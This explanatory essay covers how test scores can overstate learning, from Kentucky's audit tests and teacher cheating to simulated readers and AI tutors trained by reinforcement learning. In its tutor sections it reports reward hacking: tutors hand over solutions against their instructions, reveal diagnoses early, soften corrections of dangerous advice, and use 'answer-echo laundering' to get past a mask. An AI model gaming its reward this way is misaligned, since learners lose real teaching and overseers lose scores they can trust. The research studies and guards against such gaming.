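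### Explanations for the calculus result

Carrell and West found that professors with more than three years' experience ranked lower on calculus scores and higher on later ones. They say that they can only speculate about the reasons, and suggest three:

- Less experienced professors may stick to the material on the exam, while experienced ones teach the subject more broadly.
- Students who did well because their professor taught to the test may get a false idea of their own ability, and work less hard in later courses.
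- Students with a disappointing calculus grade may work harder afterwards to make up for it.

If the third explanation is right, the phrase "deep learning" would be misleading, since the professors whose students did best later might simply have taught calculus badly. Carrell and West had no record of what professors said in class or how long students studied, so they could not test any of the three explanations.

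*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) found a different pattern in two decades of records from the US Naval Academy, which also assigns first-year students to instructors more or less at random. In mathematics and science, a coordinator writes a common final exam and instructors don't mark their own students' papers, but they do control part of the overall course grade. Insler and colleagues could therefore separate instructors who raised exam scores from those who gave generous grades.

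Students whose instructors raised exam scores also got higher grades in the next course, while students whose instructors graded generously got lower ones. Students who had two lenient calculus instructors in a row got grades about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in their third calculus course than students who had two instructors of middling leniency. Insler and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from misleading students about how hard they need to work, not from teaching to the test.

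Calculus professors at the Air Force Academy had no control over grades, so lenient marking can't explain the result there. But an easy success on an exam could mislead students just as an easy grade could. The academies may also have differed in how much instructors knew about the exam beforehand. Air Force professors had a copy in advance, and if Naval Academy instructors knew less about theirs, they would have had to teach more of the subject to raise scores.

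Exam gains also lasted at the University of Phoenix, at least in person. Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality* (2017) describes research on 339,844 students in a first mathematics course. In face-to-face classes, an instructor at the 87th percentile raised test scores by 0.49 standard deviations more than an average instructor did, and scores in the next course by 0.48 more. In online classes, the gains were 0.14 and 0.05. How well a first test predicts later learning can therefore depend on the setting, so evaluators have to check whether it does so in theirs.

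### Kentucky's two tests

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a test called KIRIS. According to Education Week (1998), teachers could earn bonuses totaling millions of dollars statewide if their schools' scores improved enough, and schools that fell short could face sanctions such as outside intervention.

*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1999) explains that rewards for multiple-choice scores had often led to worse teaching and inflated scores, so policymakers had turned to performance assessments, which ask pupils to carry out tasks or write answers. Kentucky's test, KIRIS, was of this newer kind, and its scores rose quickly. In one year, the share of fourth-graders rated proficient in reading rose from 7% to 12%, and the share of twelfth-graders from 5% to 14% (Education Week, 1994). The state's education commissioner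 called the rise "a clear indication that Kentucky's education-reform effort is working".

If fourth-graders were reading better, their scores should also have risen on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which Kentucky's teachers had no reward for raising. But Education Week (2008) reports that from 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's KIRIS test and fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz called the state gains "bogus". *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) describes a survey in which Kentucky teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

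Researchers call a test used in this way an audit test. With both gains in standard deviations, the calculation is:

estimated score inflation = gain on the rewarded test − gain on the audit test

If scores rise by 0.4 on the rewarded test and 0.1 on the audit test, about three-quarters of the rise is inflation. This holds only under several assumptions, which Koretz and Béguin (2010) discuss in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*:

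- **The tests measure similar knowledge.** Otherwise a teacher could improve one kind of reading that only the state test covers.
- **Nobody prepares learners for the audit test.** If teachers do, it will be inflated too, and the calculation will understate the problem.
- **Learners' effort on the two tests doesn't change differently.** If pupils stop trying on a test with no consequences, honest gains will look inflated.
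- **The same kinds of learners take both tests.** A school can raise its average by leaving out weak pupils.

Kentucky shows why the last assumption matters. Its fourth-graders had also improved on NAEP by 1998, and *States Committed to Standards Reforms Reap NAEP Gains* (Hoff and Manzo, 1999) reports that other states with similar reforms had improved too. But Lauress Wise notes that while Kentucky's average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5, the share of pupils excluded from the test rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra 5% would have scored 40 points below the others, leaving them out raised the average by about 2 points, a third of the gain.

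The first assumption is harder to check. Even the two versions of NAEP show different rates of improvement among US pupils, although neither carries rewards for teachers. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* reports that NAEP showed US gains two to three times as large as those on two international tests. A modest gap between two tests is therefore weak evidence of inflation. Differences in content are a much less plausible explanation for a sharp rise on one test and a slight fall on the other, as in Kentucky. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) have since developed a model that combines state and national results into one estimate of the trend.

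### Four ways to raise a score

An audit test can show that a gain is inflated but not how teachers inflated it. To help identify how, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, propose classifying types of test preparation. Leaving cheating aside, Koretz and Béguin distinguish two types that can inflate scores: reallocation, which shifts time towards what the test covers, and coaching, which focuses on unimportant details of the test.

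| How the score rises | Example | Does understanding improve? |
|---|---|---|
| More or better teaching | An extra lesson on why the angles of a triangle add up to 180° | Yes |
| Reallocation | Dropping statistics because the test rarely covers it | Yes for tested topics, but often at the expense of others |
| Coaching | Teaching pupils to eliminate options instead of solving the problem | Very little |
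| Cheating | Changing pupils' answers | No |

Reallocation can do more damage than it seems to, because the teacher is still teaching real parts of the subject. Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics and the test covers four. A teacher moves time to those four, and pupils' mastery of them rises by 20 percentage points, while their mastery of the other six falls by 10. The test score rises by 20 points, but mastery of the whole subject rises by only (4 × 20 − 6 × 10)/10, or 2 points. The test has measured the four topics correctly, but it is a mistake to treat them as representative of all ten.

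Coaching makes even the score on a tested topic misleading. Koretz and Béguin quote a preparation book for the Massachusetts mathematics test. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, so the book advises pupils to learn the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and use their multiples. A pupil who does this can answer the question without knowing the theorem, but won't be able to find the third side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 2 and 3.

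Scores can be inflated even on a test that closely follows the curriculum. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that for inflation to occur, teachers must be able to predict something about the content, format, style or scoring of this year's test. The professors in Carrell and West's study had the most predictable test possible.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools by finding classes with both unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns of answers. They estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that the rate responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Cheating can hurt pupils as well as mislead officials. Education Week (2016) reports a study of a later cheating scandal, which found that middle-school pupils whose tests had ten or more answers changed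 scored significantly lower the next year. Part of that drop may have been the loss of the false marks. Their mathematics scores recovered in the second year, but their reading scores did not.

### When preparation teaches

Preparing pupils for a test can still be useful. If a test samples a subject well, teaching what it covers is mostly teaching the subject. Some practice with the format can also make scores more accurate, because pupils who have never seen a type of question may get it wrong even if they know the material. Koretz and Béguin accept that rewarding scores can have a large net benefit even when some of the gain is inflated. In the four-topic example, pupils did end up knowing slightly more.

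Large gains can also be genuine. For *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), Jacob and Levitt arranged for over 100 Chicago classrooms to take a second test. Scores fell sharply in the classes they had identified as likely cheaters. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, so an official who treated every large gain as fraud would have punished some of the city's best teachers.

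The retest was a good check on cheating but a weaker check on coaching, because pupils who had learned tricks for a test's usual questions could use them again on a similar test. A second test can show that preparation has taught the subject only if it varies whatever was predictable about the first.

### A second test for an AI explainer

Developers who train an AI explainer on learners' scores can use the same approach. They can reward the explainer for scores on one test, keep a second test that never affects the reward, and compare the gains on both with those of learners who had a different explainer. If the explainer raises only the rewarded score, it is probably teaching shortcuts specific to that test, like the 3:4:5 triangle.

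Koretz and Béguin suggest putting audit questions inside the main test, to avoid several problems with separate audit tests. Some of these questions would cover important content that the test usually omits, and others would cover the usual content in an unfamiliar style. For the refrigerator, a question about omitted content might be how much heat the machine gives off in a sealed room. A question in an unfamiliar style might have the learner label a sketch in place of the usual multiple-choice question about the open door. The same people answer the audit questions and the usual ones on the same occasion, and have no reason to try less hard on either.

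Developers should also measure later learning, as the Air Force study did, perhaps with Bransford and Schwartz's test of preparation for future learning. If the effect is as small as the differences between the Academy's professors, 0.05 standard deviations, a trial would need about 6,400 learners per group to detect it (16/0.05²).

Developers can also turn a second test into a target without using it in training. If they build 50 versions of an explainer and release the one with the best audit score, they have selected for that score, and that version may have scored best partly because of luck or quirks of the audit questions. They would then need a new audit test for the version they release.

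## Science news selected for reader learning: the KnowledgeGain study

Detecting an effect size of 0.2 takes about 400 learners per group, so testing 50 versions of an explainer would take about 20,000 people. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) tried to improve AI-written science news with fewer human participants. They used a language model to simulate readers, kept the articles from which these simulated readers learned something, and trained an AI writer on them. They tested the writer's articles on people only after this training.

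### Six questions about each paper

For each research paper, a language model writes six questions from the abstract. Two true-or-false questions and two multiple-choice questions are about facts in the abstract, and the other two require an inference. Every question has the option "I do not know". Readers answer the questions, read an article, and answer the same questions again without looking back. KnowledgeGain is the share of correct answers afterwards minus the share before.

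The researchers count "I do not know" as a wrong answer but record it separately, so they can tell whether an article filled a gap in someone's knowledge or corrected a false belief.

The rules for writing questions limit what the score measures. The researchers told the model to avoid questions about how a study was done and to phrase each finding as a standalone fact. For example, "Which chemical showed the strongest reported association?" is unacceptable, but "Which chemical has the strongest association with oral cavity cancers?" is fine. A reader can therefore get full marks without knowing how many people a study included, and an article can omit this without lowering its score. Soós and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for the score could sacrifice nuance, uncertainty and scientific caution.

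### News, abstracts and social media posts

In the first human study, 30 undergraduates in science and technology subjects read about 30 topics. Each topic came in three formats: the abstract, an article from the news site ScienceAlert, and a post or thread from X. Each student read ten topics in each format. The formats rotated between three groups of students, so every topic appeared in every format.

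| | Correct before | Correct after | Gain | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 21.7% | 80.3% | 58.6 points | 168 seconds |
| Abstract | 21.2% | 75.2% | 54.0 points | 92 seconds |
| Post or thread | 21.8% | 48.6% | 26.7 points | 36 seconds |

Students learned much less from the posts, partly because the questions came from the abstracts and a short post often leaves out the answers. Students did at least as well with the news articles as with the abstracts, which is impressive given the source of the questions, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

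The news articles also took nearly twice as long to read as the abstracts. Students gained about 44 points per minute of reading from posts, 35 from abstracts and 21 from news articles, so the best format depends on how long people are willing to read.

The students saw the questions before reading, so they knew what to look for. Someone who comes across the same article in the news, without seeing the questions, would probably remember less of what the test covers.

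### Building a simulated reader

A language model that simply answers the questions is a poor stand-in for a student because it knows too much. Soós and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, and made it less capable in several steps:

1. The model takes on one of five personas, which the researchers based on patterns in the students' answers. Out of every 30 simulated readers, eight are "heavy abstainers", who say they do not know unless the answer is obvious, and four are "overconfident misreaders", who tend to mix up a key detail.
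2. Before reading, the model judges whether the subject of each question would be familiar to this reader. If not, it answers "I do not know".
3. The model reads the article and writes two short versions of what the reader might remember, with a probability for each. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities.
4. The model answers from that memory alone, without the article. It gives a probability for each option, including "I do not know", and the software draws one.

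To find out what each part contributed, the researchers added them one at a time:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" | Correlation with students' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | −0.06 |
| With personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | −0.04 |
| With a memory as well | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 0.07 |
| With "I do not know" as well | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.27 |
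| With stated probabilities as well | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.26 |

Personas made almost no difference, so telling a model to be inattentive did not make it forget. Removing the article helped more. Once the model could abstain, it rarely gave wrong answers, while the students often did. Having the model state probabilities largely fixed this mismatch.

The researchers measured the overall mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical:

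mismatch = sum over the three outcomes of: students' share × ln(students' share / simulated share)

For the last row of the table, the mismatch is 0.352 × ln(0.352/0.382) + 0.407 × ln(0.407/0.310) + 0.241 × ln(0.241/0.308), or 0.023. The model answering directly had a mismatch of 4.95. But the researchers used these students' answers to create the personas and tune the simulator, so a close match in the totals is partly a result of that setup.

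The match was much worse for individual questions, with an average mismatch of 1.93. The simulated share of correct answers was off by 33 percentage points on average. The simulator missed about as many questions as students did, but often not the ones they found hard.

### Training a writer on the selected articles

Soós and colleagues then built a collection of 2,747 abstracts, each with several AI-written news articles. They kept the articles that simulated readers had learned something from and used them to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. When the trained model wrote articles on 300 new abstracts, simulated readers gained 16.8 points on average, compared with 14.9 points from a version trained without this filter.

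For the human test, the researchers compared the trained writer with the same model before training, which drafted each article and then revised it. They collected 640 readings of articles on 20 topics.

| | Untrained writer | Trained writer | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% | +1.4 points | |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | +2.6 points | .032 |
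| Raw gain | 44.6 points | 45.7 points | +1.1 points | .695 |
| Normalized gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | +0.058 | .048 |

By normalized gain, the trained writer taught readers significantly more, but by raw gain there was almost no difference.

### How one dataset gives two verdicts

The trained writer's readers knew slightly more before reading, which the articles can't have caused. Raw gain subtracts this lead in full, so most of their 2.6-point advantage after reading disappears. Normalized gain divides raw gain by the room left to improve, which was 57.6 points for the trained writer's readers and 59.0 for the other group. Using the averages in the table, the normalized gains are 45.7/57.6 = 0.79 and 44.6/59.0 = 0.76, a difference of about 0.04.

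The reported difference is larger, at 0.058, because the researchers calculated a normalized gain for each reading and then averaged them. Madsen and colleagues describe both this method, the "average of gains", and the alternative, the "gain of averages". The average of gains gives some answers much more weight than others. Each additional correct answer is worth 0.2 for a reader who starts with one of the six questions right, but 1 for a reader who starts with five right. Readers who start with all six right have no normalized gain, so 62 of the 640 readings are left out of the average.

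Nissen and colleagues found that normalized gain also tends to favour groups that start higher. A simpler approach is to compare the scores after reading and ask how much of the initial lead would have lasted. The trained writer's articles added about 1.1 points if all of the lead lasted and 2.6 if none of it did. The true figure is probably in between, which means one extra correct answer for every six to fifteen articles read.

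These p-values are weak evidence either way. The result for raw gain (p = .695) is compatible with a small benefit, because chance affects the scores on both tests and makes the difference between them noisy. The result for normalized gain (p = .048) is only just below the usual threshold of .05, and the researchers had several measures to choose from. They introduced raw gain as their measure and normalized gain as a robustness check, but then treated normalized gain as the primary measure of human learning. A further analysis, which allowed for differences between readers and topics, gave stronger evidence of a difference in normalized gain (p = .015) but still showed no significant difference in raw gain (p = .183).

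A bigger problem is that the study did not test articles from the writer trained without the filter on human readers, so the improvement could have come from training on any AI-written articles. The study is therefore modest evidence that the trained writer is slightly better, but very weak evidence that selecting articles for simulated learning caused the improvement.

The simulator was also poor at predicting which topics people would learn more about from the trained writer's articles. It got the overall direction right, but its normalized gains were about half as large as people's. Soós and colleagues recommend using the simulator during development and testing the final articles on people.

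Other substitutes for a test of learning did no better. When people compared two articles side by side, with the abstract to check them against, they preferred the trained writer's article 87% of the time, which on its own would suggest a much larger difference in learning than there was. A language model also rated how much readers would learn from each article, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's normalized gains.

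The trained writer worked only from the abstract, so it could not leak the answers to particular questions. But all the questions followed the same pattern, and it may have learned to state the kinds of fact they test. One question was whether volcanic products with a composition between basalt and rhyolite were common at Yellowstone in a certain period. The trained writer stated in its article that there were none, while the other article did not mention them. This could be a clearer explanation or a habit that suits true-or-false questions. An audit test written by people from the full papers would help distinguish between the two.

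Soós and colleagues used the simulated score only to filter training examples. They warn that optimizing for it directly, for example with reinforcement learning, might produce larger gains but could also make a writer overfit to the questions or the simulator's quirks.

### Simulated students and real ones

Researchers also use simulated learners to train and test AI tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Fourteen used simulated students, and ten measured learning in people. Only one of those ten met the reviewers' standard for testing transfer or delayed memory.

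Adak and colleagues argue that a simulated student needs to match real students in its behavior (including its mistakes), its level of knowledge, and its responses to different kinds of help. A simulator might be good enough to rank questions by difficulty but useless for comparing tutors. They also list ways a simulator can make a tutor look more effective than it is, such as when a model simulates confusion about a question it can already answer, or when the same model plays the student and judges the tutor.

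Realistic mistakes are especially hard to produce. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used real chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils on Eedi, the mathematics platform from the UK trial. They had models write a pupil's next message and compared it with what the pupil actually wrote. When the pupil had made a mistake, models only prompted to act like a student made the same one 1–3% of the time, and models trained on real chats did so 5–8% of the time. Even a prompted model given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the whole conversation, including errors, did so only 19% of the time. A perfect score is impossible because a pupil's next mistake is partly random, but the prompted models also gave correct answers too often and wrote far more than pupils do.

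Simulated learners can also rate feedback differently from real ones. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that language models overrate feedback that is very detailed or full of symbols. An explainer trained on such ratings could become harder for people to follow.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulator is valid only if its designers specify what the learner knows and how that changes with teaching. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead built simulators by training a small language model on the records of many students, then training a separate copy further for each of 60 individuals: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students.

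They scored each simulator on fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how closely the simulator matches the student's own responses, such as the move a player chose or the kinds of error in a learner's essays. Responsiveness is how often the simulator corrects a wrong response after guidance from a tutor. They compared StudentSim with GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate each student.

| | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
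|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

StudentSim did better throughout, but the chess comparison was uneven because StudentSim received a list of likely moves from Maia2, a model trained to predict human play, and GPT-5.4 did not. Maia2 on its own had a fidelity of 0.45.

The mathematics score is less impressive than it looks because always choosing the correct answer would have scored higher than StudentSim. The simulator had to pick the student's actual answer from up to four options, and the students had been right on 70.6% of the problems, so this strategy would have scored 0.71.

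Responsiveness has a similar weakness, because the target is the correct answer and not what the student did after getting help. A simulator that always answered correctly after help would get a perfect score, even if real students would often still get the answer wrong. StudentSim's simulated mathematics students corrected 88% of their mistakes after one or two guiding questions. In the UK trial, 65% of real pupils succeeded on the same question after a written hint. The two groups and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that StudentSim may be too easy to teach. Yang and colleagues say controlled studies with real students could check this.

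### A chess tutor trained on simulated players

Yang and colleagues also used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. The tutor received a position and a poor move from a real game and wrote guidance. A simulated player, based on the pooled records rather than any one person's, then chose a new move, and a chess engine scored how much better it was. The researchers multiplied this score by two others, one for describing the board correctly and one for teaching through questions.

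Eight competitive chess players rated guidance on 30 positions without knowing which tutor had written it. The guidance came from the trained tutor, the same tutor before this training, and a version trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player.

| | Before training | Trained with GPT-5.4 | Trained with StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with no seriously misleading error | 75.7% | 71.6% | 90.5% |
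| Quality of guidance (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| Suitability for a student who likes guiding questions (1–5) | 2.80 | 2.42 | 3.93 |

Accuracy and suitability, which the two additional scores had directly rewarded, improved the most. The version trained with GPT-5.4 did not have those scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the simulated player. Guidance quality improved much less. Among the three strongest raters, the gain over the untrained tutor was only 0.14 points.

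All of these results are experts' opinions of the guidance. Nobody tested whether people who read it played better chess afterwards, in the same position or a new one. Yang and colleagues present the tutor as a proof of concept and leave learning outcomes to a later study.

Without the score for asking questions, a tutor rewarded only for the player's next move would do best by naming the best move. In StudentSim's own results, simulated players found the best move 99.6% of the time when a tutor corrected them directly, which usually meant naming the move, but only 76% of the time when the tutor asked guiding questions.

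## AI tutors trained on a student's test score: the Eduardo experiments

A mathematics tutor can raise a simulated student's score by giving the answer. Researchers at ETH Zurich trained AI tutors on simulated students' test scores in 2025 and again in 2026, and the tutors' behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers tested the student.

### How a tutor learns from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many things, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. For a tutor, one round works like this:

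1. The tutor and a simulated student discuss a problem.
2. The student takes a test.
3. Software converts the result into a number, the reward.
4. The software repeats this several times with the same problem and compares the rewards. It then adjusts the tutor so that the messages in the better dialogues become more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

The reward comes only at the end, so every tutor message in a successful dialogue gets credit, including useless ones. Training also doesn't systematically change habits that don't affect the reward.

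The student is another language model, and it stays the same throughout training. Using a model as the student allows far more scores to be collected than people could provide. A typical Eduardo run has 100 rounds of 256 dialogues, with 16 attempts at the test after each dialogue, which produces about 410,000 test answers in 10 to 12 hours.

### Testing the same problem again

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a tutor that later work calls TutorRL. The tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, and the student, Llama-3.1-8B, were both small open-weight models. They discussed mathematics problems that the student could solve alone 1% to 60% of the time. After each dialogue, the student tried the same problem eight more times with the whole conversation still in its context.

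If the tutor had stated the solution, the student could therefore read it during the test. To discourage this, the researchers had another language model judge whether the tutor had given too much away and whether its manner was helpful. If the judge objected on either count, they subtracted a penalty, λ:

reward = share of attempts that were correct − λ (if the judge objects)

Suppose the student gets all eight attempts right when the tutor gives the solution, and five when the tutor only guides. The reward is then 1 − λ for giving the solution and 0.625 for guiding, so guiding gets the higher reward only if λ is above 0.375. If the tutor is worse at guiding and the student gets only two attempts right, λ has to be above 0.75. The penalty needed to favor guiding therefore depends on how well the tutor already guides.

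The researchers tried several penalties and tested the resulting tutors on 500 new problems:

| | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

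With no penalty, training tripled the rate of handover, in which the tutor gives the student the solution outright or leaves only trivial work. Training on the score overrode the tutor's instruction never to reveal the answer. In one dialogue, the tutor's first message worked through every case of an equation and ended with the final answer. This is reward hacking, because the tutor raised its reward in a way that defeated the reward's purpose.

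A larger penalty generally reduced handover but also lowered the student's success rate. We can't tell how much of that drop came from less learning, because a student that can see the answer will succeed whether or not it has learned anything.

A tutor can also avoid a leakage penalty and still teach badly. In one dialogue that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as a good example, the problem describes someone who presses the square-root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The student model has to find what the squaring key would have given. The original number was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor led the student to 81 and congratulated the student on it. The judge's instructions covered leakage and style, and the test score served as the check on the mathematics.

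In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe handover by a tutor that guides a group of simulated medical students through a patient's case. An early version of the reward emphasised whether the group reached the right diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it too early, which the researchers call the "spoiler shortcut". When they rewarded friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections of dangerous suggestions. They don't report how often either happened.

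Their final reward came from a language model that scored the tutor's messages on open questions, analysis of each student and medical accuracy, with a large penalty for unsafe advice. Giving away the diagnosis no longer earns the tutor a higher reward, but the reward now depends on the model's judgment of the teaching rather than on any test of the students.

### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

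*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) also trained tutors on a student's test score, but used a different test. The title is a term from the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven for the problem that a student gets stuck with too little help, but a tutor who gives too much does the work for them. The tutors, named Eduardo, came in four sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters (4B to 27B). The student was again Llama-3.1-8B, and its mistakes were real because it wasn't asked to act confused.

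The researchers tested near transfer by giving the student a variant of the problem it had discussed. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the variants by changing each problem's numbers or story but keeping the method of solution. For example, the student might discuss the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and then be tested on the sum for 34,034, which is 50. They rejected variants that were much easier or harder for the student than the original, and published 8,671 pairs of problems.

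Before the test, software also replaced each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so the student could see only its own messages.

Finally, each dialogue had to meet two pass-or-fail conditions, which another language model judged:

- **No handover.** The tutor fails if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. Turning a hint into a question doesn't help. "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x.
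- **Correctness.** The tutor fails if it says something false, confirms a wrong step or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. This condition also covers some other faults, such as getting the student to repeat the tutor's words.

### The reward and an example

Let "pre" and "post" be the shares of 16 attempts at the variant that the student gets right before and after the dialogue. The reward is:

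- **−0.2** if the dialogue fails either condition;
- **(post − pre) / (1 − pre) × brevity factor** if it passes both and the student improves;
- **post − pre** if it passes both and the student does not improve.

The middle line contains Hake's normalized gain. The brevity factor is 1 if the tutor's messages and hidden reasoning stay within set lengths, and falls towards 0 as they get longer.

Before any tutoring, the student solved the 34,034 problem in 3 of 16 attempts. Suppose four different dialogues follow:

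| What the tutor does | Correct after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions until the student finds the factors of 85,085 | 9 of 16 | (9 − 3)/(16 − 3) = 0.46 |
| Does the same, but every message is twice the permitted length | 9 of 16 | 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23 |
| Confuses the student | 1 of 16 | (1 − 3)/16 = −0.125 |
| Lists the factors, which the student copies | 9 of 16 | −0.2 |

Without the pass-or-fail conditions, the last dialogue would earn 0.46, the same as the first.

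TutorRL's penalty had to outweigh the extra marks from handover. If handover brings no extra marks on a masked variant, a small fixed penalty should be enough to make it a bad choice. Macina and colleagues used −0.2 for all four sizes of tutor.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part of the recipe did, the researchers trained the 4B tutor once with the full recipe and once with each part removed in turn. They gave all four versions the same masked test on 494 new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged handover. It had written the variants but had not judged any dialogues during training.

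| Version | Transfer gain (95% interval) | Handover | Preferred to a human teacher's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | 31% | 78% |
| Without the pass-or-fail conditions | +0.23 (0.20 to 0.27) | 61% | 65% |
| Without the variant problem | +0.23 (0.19 to 0.27) | 47% | 56% |
| Without the mask | +0.24 (0.20 to 0.27) | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

For the last column, a scoring model compared the tutor's next message with what a human teacher had written at the same point in 500 mathematics dialogues.

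The transfer gains are almost identical. A developer who looked only at them would have no reason to choose one version over another, even though one version handed over the solution about twice as often as the full recipe did. The intervals allow a real difference of a few hundredths in transfer gain, but not one as large as the differences in how often the versions handed over the solution.

The 13% does not show that removing the mask reduces handover. The version without the mask often used up its space on hidden reasoning, so 40% of its dialogues ended early and 27% of its messages reached the student blank, which meant those messages couldn't give anything away.

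The reason handover was higher without the variant problem is less obvious, since the no-handover condition still applied. The judge used in training may have missed some handovers. A test on the original problem would have rewarded those, because the student only had to copy the answer into its notes. Missed handovers could also explain some of the 31% that remained with the full recipe.

The case for the pass-or-fail conditions is also weaker on a second set of dialogues, from Eedi, where the scoring model rated the tutor's message above the teacher's 74% of the time without the conditions and 72% with them.

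Results for the other sizes varied. The 14B tutor handed over the solution in 98% of dialogues before training and 32% afterwards. The 27B tutor did so in 9% both before and after, so its low rate came from the model the researchers started with. Its transfer gain rose from +0.22 to +0.29 with training.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found handover in 29% of dialogues with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Macina and colleagues found it in 93% with the same model. The two studies used different judges and instructions, so their rates are comparable only within each study.

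### Why copying survives the mask

Suppose the tutor says that 85,085 is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, and the student replies, "So 85,085 = 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, and the sum is 53." The mask hides the tutor's message but leaves the student's copy of the factorization visible. During development, the researchers saw tutors give the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering".

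The number 53 is useless for the variant, but the rest of the copied line still shows the method. Here it also gives most of the answer, because 34,034 is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17. Other variants share less with the original, but copied steps can still serve as a worked example.

The student, Llama-3.1-8B, does not change during the dialogue, so its expected test score depends only on its original ability and the text in its context. Identical notes lead to the same expected score whether the student worked them out or copied them. A person, however, may remember a solution better after working it out than after copying it. The test measures how useful the notes are, which for a person is only part of learning.

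Handover therefore had a different role here than in TutorRL. With the answer visible and no penalty, handover was the easiest way to get a high reward, and training made it much more common. On the masked variant, handover had no measurable effect on the reward, so training gave the tutor no reason to stop. We don't know whether training without the conditions also made handover more common, because the untrained 4B tutor's rate of 17% comes from a run in which 70% of its messages were blank.

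The student had a transfer gain of +0.10 even with that mostly blank tutor. Two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues produced gains of +0.13 and +0.14. The researchers conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, because writing out one solution helps it with the next.

A control group would show how much of the gain comes from tutoring. The student could write about the problem in reply to only blank messages, then take the same test. If its score rose by 0.10, tutoring would account for only 0.15 of the full recipe's 0.25 gain.

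### What training added and removed

The researchers also compared the 27B tutor's behaviour before and after training. They used 100 situations from real tutoring sessions, with a different language model as the student, and had a judge sort the tutor's actions into 13 kinds.

| Share of the tutor's actions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
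| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one situation, the student had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic, meaning that it grows by the same amount each time. The untrained tutor explained that Katie's sequence was arithmetic because each number was 2 more than the last, and told the student which option to check. The trained tutor asked the student for the key difference between Katie's sequence and Tom's, and the student gave the explanation.

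Explaining and supplying answers probably declined because the no-handover condition penalises them. The condition doesn't specifically reward asking for justification, and the tutor could have turned to hints or analogies instead. Macina and colleagues suggest that the tutor came to ask why more often because this makes the student write out its reasoning, which is the only part of the dialogue the student can see during the test.

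That is plausible, but the reward may not be the only cause. The tutor's instructions during training included the claim that students remember best what they "choose, work out, and put into their own words", which may also have contributed. Counting the same actions in the version trained without the mask would help separate the two explanations.

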